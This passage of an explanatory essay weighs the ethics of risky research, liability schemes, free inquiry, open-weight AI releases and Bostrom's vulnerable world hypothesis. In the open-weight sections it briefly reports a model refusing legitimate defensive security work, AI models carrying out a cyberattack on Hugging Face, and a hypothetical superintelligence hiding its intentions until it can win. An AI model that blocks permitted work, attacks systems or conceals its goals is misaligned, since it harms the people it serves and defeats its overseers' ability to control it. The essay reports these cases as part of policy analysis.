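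This is clear enough when everyone knows who will suffer. When nobody knows, contractualists disagree about when to consider people's objections. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses an example in which parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people on the ground who never fly. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a severe injury, so about ten of them will be severely injured.

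Contractualists who judge *ex ante*, or before the event, compare each resident's tiny risk with each passenger's certain loss if the flights stopped, and they allow the flights. Contractualists who judge *ex post*, or after the event, say that somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, and this person's objection counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be. They therefore have to ban air travel and many other activities.

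The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging risks before the event, which seems right in one of his examples. A million children face a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick would allow the riskier vaccine because each child has reason to prefer those odds. But he would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail a thousand children whom doctors could identify beforehand, even though about the same number would die.

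Endörfer objects that this approach is callous to people who turn out to be unlucky. If the right compensation for losing an arm is a million dollars, the right compensation for a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is one dollar. Someone who counts only that chance can't easily explain why the farmer whom the debris hits should get more. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes weighing both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

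Barbara Fried, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists face a problem whether they judge risks before or after the event. Before the event, if the risks and benefits are spread evenly, each person will choose the principle with the best expected result for them. That is roughly the principle with the best total, so contractualists reach the same answer as utilitarians. After the event, the unlucky person could veto almost any useful activity, since hardly anyone would agree to certain death so that others could have a new bridge. Fried concludes that people can regulate ordinary risky conduct only by allowing small benefits to many to justify a serious harm to one. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recognised much the same dilemma but set out to defend contractualism against it.

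Fried acknowledges that her argument that the answers coincide depends on the even spread. She thinks exceptions are unusual in cases of bodily harm, but they are common in dangerous research, because the patients who hope for a treatment and the strangers who might die in an outbreak are often different people. In such cases contractualists have a distinct argument. They can say, without counting patients, that a patient who will certainly die without the treatment has a stronger claim than a stranger who faces a one-in-a-million risk.

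But refusing to count people leads to a result that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose that the treatment would improve each patient's chance of survival by only 1 in 2,000,000, while the research exposed each of 1,000 strangers to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death. If we compare one patient with one stranger, the stranger has the stronger objection, and the research has to stop. Yet if there are a billion patients, the treatment would be expected to save 500 of them, while the strangers' expected deaths would be 0.001. The only way to avoid stopping the research is to consider how many patients there are. Fried's objection therefore shows that numbers matter, though not that they are all that matters, and it leaves open Hansson's question about who shares the benefits.

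### Two ways to endanger eight billion people

Most of these theories ask what a risk means for each person, so they have difficulty with a danger that everyone shares. Suppose that in one case each of the 8 billion people alive faces an independent 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, as if from a trace of poison in the world's food. In another case there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that all 8 billion die together, and otherwise nobody dies. Each person's risk is the same in both, and so is the expected number of deaths:

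- 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

The independent risks will almost certainly kill between about 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the shared risk will very probably kill nobody and will otherwise kill everyone.

| Approach | Does it separate the cases? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | No | 8,000 in both |
| Threshold for each person's probability | No | 1 in 1,000,000 in both |
| Contractualists judging before the event | Not on these figures | Each person has the same small objection in both |
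| Contractualists judging after the event | Yes | Deaths are nearly certain only when the risks are independent |
| Smith on normalcy | Only if the causes differ | What matters is whether a death would need special explanation |
| Hansson on averaging | Yes | Only the independent deaths average out |
| Nozick on compensation | Yes | Only the independent deaths leave someone to pay and be paid |

Contractualists who judge after the event must forbid the poison, because somebody will die of it. Surprisingly, they may discount the objections to the shared risk, because probably nobody will die. Endörfer says that a harm is foreseeable when the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one. That chance is practically 100 percent for the poison and one in a million for the shared risk. He also presents a second version as the same test, under which a harm is foreseeable if each of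 *n* people faces a probability of roughly 1/*n*. Both cases easily pass this version, since each person's risk is one in a million, which is 8,000 times greater than one in 8 billion. The two versions can agree only when people's risks are independent, and extinction is the clearest case in which those risks are not.

On Smith's account, a group cannot be at high risk unless some member of it is, so spreading or concentrating a danger makes no difference in itself. A machine that drew one number from a million and killed everybody if a particular number came up would infringe 8 billion rights. A danger that would kill everybody only after a long run of failures would infringe none. Smith can therefore condemn the poison but excuse a laboratory that could end the world, provided that it has enough safeguards.

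Hansson gives a better reason for treating the cases differently. People rely on expected deaths because good and bad luck even out over many decisions. With seat belts, for example, a lower expected number of deaths reliably means fewer actual deaths. The same reasoning works for the poison, but no later good luck can make up for the death of everyone. Hansson mentions nuclear war as something that would not average out even if people used expected deaths to make every decision. His argument removes the usual reason for treating the two figures of 8,000 as equivalent, but it doesn't show how much worse the shared risk is.

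Contractualists who judge before the event could also reconsider what each person stands to lose. Most people care about what outlasts them, and someone who dies with everyone else leaves behind none of the children, friends and unfinished work that someone who dies of the poison does. That is a personal reason, of the kind Scanlon's theory admits, and it makes the shared risk worse for each individual even at the same probability. This argument still leaves out the people who would have been born later, since they have no standpoint from which to object.

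### Why paying afterwards fails

The simplest way to respect a right is to ask its holder for consent. For a worldwide danger, 8 billion people would have to agree, and Hansson points out that if everyone at risk had a veto, people would block each other's cars and heating as well as laboratories. Paying people in advance is a little more practical. If each person would accept 10 dollars for a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death, the world's consent would cost 80 billion dollars, plus the enormous cost of finding everyone, and some people would refuse any price.

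Nozick therefore considered letting people act without consent and compensate their victims later, but gave several reasons why this could not be the general rule. Someone may think a neighbour lucky to have broken his arm and won 2,000 dollars. But he would spend a month in fear if a stranger told him that he might break his arm during that month, and would pay him the same amount if he did. Nobody would compensate the people who were frightened but not injured. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and some people could not afford to pay. Nozick hesitated to ban risky acts by people without money or insurance, because many of those acts would never hurt anyone. But he also asked why some people should "bear the costs of others' freedom".

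A defendant's inability to pay matters most when the possible harm is huge. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion can earn $50 million by releasing a product that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for the world. But the company cannot lose more than the $10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it can still expect to profit from the release. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages judgment-proof. A lone researcher with a house and a pension becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of damage.

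Compulsory insurance reduces the problem but does not remove it. If insurers could pay out 100 billion dollars between them, they would have to charge at least 10 million for the cover. That is ten times what the company risked before, but still only 1 percent of the expected damage, and the release would still be profitable. The insurance would also pay nothing if the disaster destroyed the insurer.

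An ingenious suggestion of Nozick's fails for a similar reason. Since the dead cannot collect compensation, Nozick proposed that people sell their right to it in advance to a firm that buys many such claims. This would give the victims of the poison some compensation for their risk. But nobody would buy a claim that falls due only when the buyer, the courts and the money are gone too.

One response is to forbid such risks instead of pricing them. The article *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends the principle that it is wrong for people to impose a risk of more harm than they could realistically repair, even if the harm is of a kind that can be repaired. This principle would rule out the shared risk without any estimate of its probability. Taken strictly, it would also rule out anything with the faintest chance of causing a global disaster, so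 it needs some account of which chances count as real.

Another response is to make the actor pay before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI should be liable for the harm their systems cause even when they were not careless, and should have to carry insurance. For damage too large to insure, Weil relies on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually in the United States only for malicious or reckless conduct. He wants courts to award them after smaller accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

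Suppose the product in the example above also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a modest accident that its maker could easily pay for. If the court adds 10 billion dollars in punitive damages after such an accident, the expected penalty is 1 billion dollars, which matches the expected damage from the catastrophe. The company now has a reason to stop, or to spend a lot on making the product safer.

The scheme requires courts to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened, which is difficult. It also requires small accidents that give warning of large ones. In the example the penalty already takes everything the company owns, so if warning accidents were rarer than 1 in 10, the penalty would have to be larger than the company could pay. If a danger produced no accident before the catastrophe, its maker would never go to court.

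The European Union has taken a more conventional approach. Its 2024 directive on defective products makes manufacturers of software, including AI systems, liable without proof of fault for deaths, injuries and property damage, but does not require insurance or punitive damages. It gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who gives a program away is not liable under it for harm the program causes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

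## The case for letting knowledge circulate

Weil's scheme for AI developers requires courts to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and Feinberg's rules require similar estimates from legislators. Defenders of free inquiry doubt that anyone makes such estimates well enough to deserve the power to suppress a finding. They defend a presumption that people may investigate, publish and share unless someone else proves that they should not, though few think that everyone may publish anything. This presumption matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever bears the burden of proof will then lose. Evidence about unprecedented disasters is nearly always poor, so who bears the burden often decides the outcome.

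### Censors make mistakes

The classic argument comes from the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill wrote that people who suppress an opinion because they think it false treat their own certainty as absolute. The court that condemned Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young probably did so in good faith. Even when the censors are right, the public loses something, because people understand a true belief better after defending it against a rival.

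One objection is that governments are just as fallible when they levy taxes and wage wars, yet nobody concludes that they should stop. Mill replied that it is reasonable to act on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it, but anyone who forbids those attempts has no such grounds for confidence. Censorship differs from a bad tax because it silences the people who would have corrected the mistake.

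This argument does not apply directly to dangerous research, because the censor usually thinks the finding is true. But Mill also answered censors who appeal to harm instead of falsehood, writing that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion". A board that judges a paper too dangerous to print is making a prediction about attackers, treatments and rival laboratories. If it keeps the paper secret, most people who could show that the prediction is wrong will never see the paper.

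That is a good reason to distrust secret review, however high the stakes. It is a weaker reason to publish, because Mill trusted human judgment only on the condition that people can correct their errors. An overcautious board can still publish a method next year, although patients may die in the meantime, but a board that publishes too soon cannot take the method back. Mill's condition therefore does not hold when a mistake could start a pandemic, even though he complained that people accept arguments for free discussion but refuse to apply them to extreme cases.

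Mill also gave less protection to words that lead directly to violence. He wrote that a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Nobody there has time to reply before the mob acts. Detailed instructions for mass killing are not much like either example, and lawyers disagree about whether to treat them as speech at all.

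### Benefits that nobody planned

Another argument starts from how badly people predict the uses of research. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, attributes it to people he calls "the scientific faithful", whose views he only partly shares. They point out that breeding experiments on fruit flies eventually led to medical genetics and abstract work on computation led to the internet, results nobody could have promised in advance.

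The harms of sharing knowledge are often easier to picture than the benefits. A reviewer can imagine an attacker and a terrible use, while the benefits may come from thousands of later papers by people the reviewer has never heard of. Officials also know that the public will blame them if an attack happens but not if a cure goes undiscovered.

Suppose one finding in a hundred eventually saves 10,000 lives, and nobody can tell beforehand which one. Each finding then saves 100 lives on average. A reviewer who suppresses a finding because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people prevents 1 expected death and gives up 100 expected lives saved. But if the same 1 in 1,000 chance is a chance of 10 million deaths, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, far more than the 100 the finding saves on average.

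The argument therefore supports a generous rule for research in general, but it fails when a particular catastrophe is easier to foresee than any benefit. Kitcher thinks even the faithful would accept this. He imagines a discovery that some mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. The faithful would agree that scientists must not pursue it, but would add that such cases are extremely rare.

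### Science as a right

These arguments depend on what free inquiry achieves, so bad enough consequences can defeat them. Some people make the stronger claim that scientific freedom is a right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2020) repeated this duty in its guidance on science. If scientists have such a right, a government needs a reason strong enough to override it before stopping a project, and it is not enough that the expected harms slightly outweigh the expected benefits.

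A 2025 feature from Freie Universität Berlin gives the usual argument for the right, that research can hardly discover significant truths when outsiders bend it to confirm political or religious views. The covenant also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Beiter (2019) warns that governments could read this second right as permission to regulate all of science, at the expense of scientists' freedom.

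The freedom to seek the truth explains why a government may not forbid a question because it dislikes the likely answer. It gives much less protection to a virologist whose experiment endangers the neighbours, since it does not include a freedom to use any means. If the neighbours have a right not to be exposed to dangerous risks, that right conflicts with the virologist's, and neither can be absolute. Scientific freedom then means that a restriction needs a stronger justification, but a real danger of mass death could provide one.

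### Kitcher's use of Mill against research

Kitcher argued that Mill's principles can count against some research. On his reading, Mill valued free expression because people need it to work out what sort of life they want and then to pursue it. If research reduced some people's freedom to choose and pursue their way of life, a follower of Mill would have a reason to object.

He was thinking of research into whether women or ethnic minorities are by nature less suited to prestigious work. In the society he describes, most people publicly reject old beliefs about a disadvantaged group's inferiority, but many still half-hold them. He then sets five conditions:

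- Evidence of inferiority would partly revive the old belief, while evidence against it would do little to remove what is left of it.
- A revival would make the group's lives worse, for instance because governments would cut programmes that help its members.
- People give the belief more credence than reliable methods would justify.
- The evidence will probably be inconclusive, so a careful judge would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5.
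- The bias is strong enough that most people will treat this 0.5 as nearly 1.

When all five hold, the research is likely to hurt the group, can hardly help it, and will probably not settle the question. Kitcher concluded that scientists ought not to do it. But he opposed a ban, because people would take it as proof that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the banned researchers could pose as heirs of Galileo. He also wanted doubtful cases decided in favor of free inquiry, so that scientists would abandon a project only when its bad consequences were clear.

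Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, replied that scientists can deal with such research without restricting it. She relied on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a community produces knowledge only if it has public places for criticism, shared standards, a habit of responding to critics, and equality of intellectual authority among its members. A research programme that keeps ignoring its critics fails this test, so other people may refuse to accept its claims or to base policy on them. Eigi also discusses Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin's objection that if conscientious scientists avoid a topic, they leave it to people with fewer scruples.

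Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, argued that if a ban would look like concealment, so would an informal agreement among scientists to avoid a topic, and that Kitcher therefore has no good reason to prefer the agreement. Victor thinks human rights could justify explicit limits.

The research in Kitcher's example does harm because people believe more than the evidence supports, whereas a method for making a pathogen does harm because it works. Longino's kind of criticism can discredit a bad theory, but it cannot make such a method ineffective. Kitcher's basic point is stronger in the biological case, since people who die in an epidemic can no longer pursue any kind of life. Talisse and Aikin's objection applies there too, because a voluntary rule would restrain only the scientists who were already careful.

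### Howard's case against licensing AI

In 2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models and suggested that governments might license their development. Jeremy Howard (2023), of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early reply in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he said, is to keep the model from the public and offer a filtered service instead. But people inside the company would still have the full model, and could retrain it, study it and use it to build better ones.

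Howard then considered two futures. If AI proves useful but not overwhelming, licensing will be unnecessary and will mostly protect established firms, an outcome society can live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will give it to a few companies, the officials who supervise them, and whoever steals a copy. These groups could become more powerful than any state. Howard feared that nobody could undo this, so he urged regulators to follow the medical rule "first, do no harm."

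The risk of irreversible harm weakens this argument less than the others, because the disaster it warns of could also be permanent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made a similar point, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute still considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

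Releasing models may not solve the problem. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source AI has not genuinely disrupted the established oligopolies. Someone who downloads a model no longer depends on the company that made it, but still lacks the computing power to build the next one. Release therefore frees users from a gatekeeper more than it weakens the few leading companies.

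Howard also thought that if everyone had the best AI, the many people who want to protect others would outmatch the few who want to hurt them. That is plausible for fraud or burglary, where society can absorb the crimes it fails to stop. But if only one person in ten million wanted to kill on a large scale, there would be 800 such people in the world. With a sufficiently deadly weapon available, the majority would have to stop every one of them.

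Howard also claimed that controls would fail anyway. Anyone can copy stolen weights, and training a model like GPT-4 cost perhaps 100 million dollars, which thousands of companies could afford. Stopping people from training models together on networked home computers would require surveillance that few free societies would accept. These are serious objections to permanent control, but a delay can still be useful. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If that gap lasts, defenders have about six months to spot a danger and prepare for it.

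### Many defenders

In computer security, experts have long distrusted systems that are safe only while their design stays secret. In July 2026 a group of technology companies applied this reasoning to AI in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that many independent teams will find more faults in a model than its developer can, that a few closed models create single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models.

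The signatories had a recent example. That month, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its engineers first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, but its safeguards could not identify their work as defensive. Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that they then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack quickly (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, carried by Formosa Deportiva).

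This is evidence that open models help defenders, though it is one incident and Hugging Face has an interest in open models. An attacker could have used GLM 5.2 as freely as Hugging Face's engineers did. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic reported in September that the next version, GLM-5.3, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest too. Researchers have tried to measure whether open releases help attackers or defenders more.

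The argument also assumes that a defence can arrive in time. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within days, and most successful attacks on software cause financial loss rather than deaths. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a file takes to download. Howard's partial answer is to protect the dangerous equipment itself. If AI could help someone misuse a machine that prints DNA, he wrote, it could also help defenders find and secure such machines, which would be a much smaller job than policing every computer. This works even against irreversible harm if the defenders finish before the attackers begin, so it is a good argument for securing the machines before releasing a model that could help people misuse them.

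### What the defenders want proved

Howard would place hardly any burden on developers. He argued that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, so the law should regulate uses, hold people who misuse models liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. But liability, like Mill's poison register, is weak against attackers who do not fear capture, and nobody has to disclose anything to run a downloaded model at home. Howard's confidence also rested partly on a forecast that AI able to transform the world had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. That forecast has held up poorly. In July 2026, Willison reports, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

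A guest commentator in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) proposed a more exact test. Powerful open models should be legal by default, and a government that wants to restrict one should have to show three things:

- The model poses an unacceptable risk, after weighing proven dangers against the benefits of release.
- No less costly measure would reduce the risk enough. Such measures include screening by the companies that sell dangerous materials.
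- The evidence meets a minimum threshold of confidence.

Restriction is therefore a last resort, except for technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use. The AI Frontiers commentator admits that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model's weights after discovering a danger. The commentator would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes, and document their reasons for releasing the model.

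Requiring that less burdensome measures be tried first is sensible at any level of risk. Requiring confidence in the risk estimates is more questionable. The AI Frontiers commentator calculates risk by multiplying probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates, so an uncertain estimate always counts for less. But uncertainty can also raise the expected harm, as it did for the project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people.

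The threshold has no number, so much depends on how officials would apply it. If it requires a record of past disasters, no unprecedented danger can meet it. The rule is much more reasonable if careful testing before release can meet the threshold, and the outside evaluations that the commentator accepts would then supply the evidence. The July letter is ambiguous in the same way, because its signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and a laboratory test might or might not count as a demonstration.

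The commentator wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. By the following summer AI systems were hacking effectively, so the evidence for restriction is now stronger, at least for cyberattacks. Yet hardly anyone in the dispute openly asks for a general ban. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Willison quotes it as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Anthropic's chief executive prefers chip controls, mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on training cheap models on the answers of expensive ones. It adds that these measures favour companies that already own the computing power, while Nvidia, which signed the letter, gains when many small builders need chips.

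### Waiting for a first small disaster

Alexander takes a neutral position between the two camps and offers a different rule. He argues that people should campaign for restrictions before a disaster only when waiting for a first, smaller one would be too late. Societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has happened, so campaigning beforehand uses up political goodwill for little result.

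A hostile superintelligent AI passes this test because it would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking does not, since governments would act long before hackers brought down the internet. Bioterrorism is a harder case. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state attackers is zero. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks governments would ban open models after an AI-assisted attack with even two victims.

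Alexander raises the best objection himself, which is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose bioterrorists make one attempt every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's death toll to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in those two years is about 67 percent, so there would probably be no smaller attack to serve as a warning. He replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent. At one a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14 percent.

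Waiting for a small attack before banning open releases is safe only if the models already released by then are too weak to help with a large one, because a ban could not recall them. Developers would therefore have to stop releasing more capable models some time before models become capable enough to help with a large attack, and somebody would have to judge when that is without having seen an attack.

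## The case for restriction in advance

Advocates of restriction in advance think knowledge that could enable mass killing normally has to be withheld before any attack has shown how dangerous it is, rather than after a small disaster. Punishment afterwards is a poor substitute when some attackers expect to die and nobody can recall the copies of a published method. The last chance to prevent the harm may come before publication, or even before discovery.

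### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named these dangers "information hazards", which he defined as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A false rumour about a medicine can also hurt people, but it can be corrected with the truth, whereas an accurate weapon design has no error to correct.

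Three of his categories matter most for dangerous research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. Once the United States had exploded an atomic bomb, every other government knew that one could be built. An attention hazard comes from pointing out what matters among facts that are already public. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm, so an article that identifies the most promising ones saves them a long search. As defenders get better at identifying society's worst weaknesses, what they publish therefore also becomes more useful to attackers.

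Attention hazards weaken a common defence of publication, that the facts were available anyway. They also weaken the case for censorship, because trying to hide something suggests that it is worth finding. The British government's attempt to ban the spy memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s turned a book that Bostrom calls "rather dull" into a bestseller.

Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large that people may gather and share too little of it even after counting the risks. He also warned that secrecy has often served special interests. He left two policies open. Universities could give up their unconditional commitment to the pursuit of truth and let outsiders help decide which fields to promote, leave alone or impede. Or they could keep the commitment, on the grounds that convenient exceptions would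 wear away the fragile habit of honest inquiry. By his definition, losing that habit would itself be an information hazard, so the concept alone can't settle whether to publish.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

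Bostrom argues that we were lucky that nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, and so spread the secret. If the government then banned nuclear physics, it could not explain the ban, and the students it expelled would speculate about the reason until some guessed it. Any one of them could then publish it, an instance of what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, after the first cities burned, people would accept informers, police raids on homes and summary execution for possessing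 forbidden materials.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

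The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no dependable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Most pursue money, status or comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

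A black ball could be dangerous in several ways, which he sorted into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks before they happen |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that destroys the enemy's ability to reply | An authority that can bind states |
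| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | An authority that makes every state control its polluters |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that careful people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

The fears about dangerous biology and open AI models are mostly of Type 1. Whether a technology belongs to this type depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people needed a year to produce a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough to end it.

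### Four ways out

The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, and society could escape the predicted harm by changing any one of them. It could restrict technology, change people's motives, police far more effectively, or govern the whole world.

Selective restraint makes sense, though ending all invention would be a catastrophe. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. A cheaper way of enriching uranium would lower the price of electricity a little and remove one of the main barriers to building a bomb, so the world is better off without it. Delay helps even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine may then be ready before the weapon it protects against. However, he regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because other people will rediscover what was censored.

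Changing people's motives would have to work almost perfectly to reduce the risk much. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes 8,000 people. Suppose also that the unknown number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance of devastation is about 98 percent. Halving their number to 4,000 lowers it only to about 90 percent. Bostrom reasons the same way and estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

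He therefore turns to policing and describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

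Even this would fail if one country refused to join. The fatal pandemic could begin in a state that valued privacy too highly to watch its own citizens, so he adds strong global governance. In theory, he says, a single dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

Both capacities take years to build, so Bostrom doubts that building them could wait for a warning, whereas Alexander hopes that restrictions on open models can. A scientific journal might publish a finding one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could turn it into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond. Clear warnings don't guarantee action, since decades of open fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off.

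### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether these measures would be desirable overall, and he says little about their drawbacks because he considers them well known.

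His practical suggestions are modest and include background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of equipment, protection for whistleblowers, and stricter checks by biotechnology suppliers on their customers. He would also prefer that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. Howard, who opposes licensing AI, also wanted to secure such machines, so the two sides agree on at least one measure.

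The argument for surveillance does not justify censoring scientists. The policing he imagines would stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as preparing a massacre, and publishing a virology paper is not one of them. He says that effective policing and global governance together would make it safe to keep inventing. A society that refuses to watch everybody therefore has more reason to restrict a few laboratories, suppliers and publications.

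### The tyranny objection

Total surveillance could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent. Mill thought the power to prevent crime was far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, and no government has ever had a preventive power like total surveillance. Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone else timid and conventional. He adds that if a bad ideology took hold in a world government, people might never get the chance to show that a different system worked better.

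Bostrom's earlier paper, *Information Hazards*, strengthens the objection. In it, he observed that people may trust the government that builds a database but not later governments that inherit it, and he asked readers to imagine a twenty-first-century Stalin searching citizens' old emails. He also listed permanent totalitarianism, possibly on a global scale, among the most significant threats to humanity's whole future. By that standard, a lasting world tyranny could be worse than devastation as he defines it, because the survivors of an attack that killed 15 percent of humanity could rebuild.

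Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and could let each official see only what the task required. This would help against a corrupt officer but much less against a government that had already taken control of the independent bodies. His best reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a crude one built in panic. He thinks that people who had just lost several cities would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and a government in that mood would design few safeguards. But the careful system's safeguards would have to survive the same panic, and its cameras would already be in place.

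Lastly, he says that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Whether it is depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a black ball will kill 1.2 billion people, and that total surveillance would certainly prevent it. Surveillance would then save 12 million lives in expectation. Now suppose it also adds a 1 percent chance of a world tyranny that removes a tenth of the value of each of 8 billion lives. The expected loss is equivalent to 8 million lives per generation, so surveillance is worth the risk if the tyranny lasts one generation but not if it lasts two. Doubling or halving either probability could also reverse the answer.

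### Changing people instead

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also think modern technology has made humanity unsafe, but they would rather improve people morally than monitor them. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) argues that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Anyone who drives through a town could kill several people, but very few people ever get the chance to save that many, because those people must already be in danger. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO campaign that eradicated it took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas spreading a disease doesn't require that much time or cooperation.

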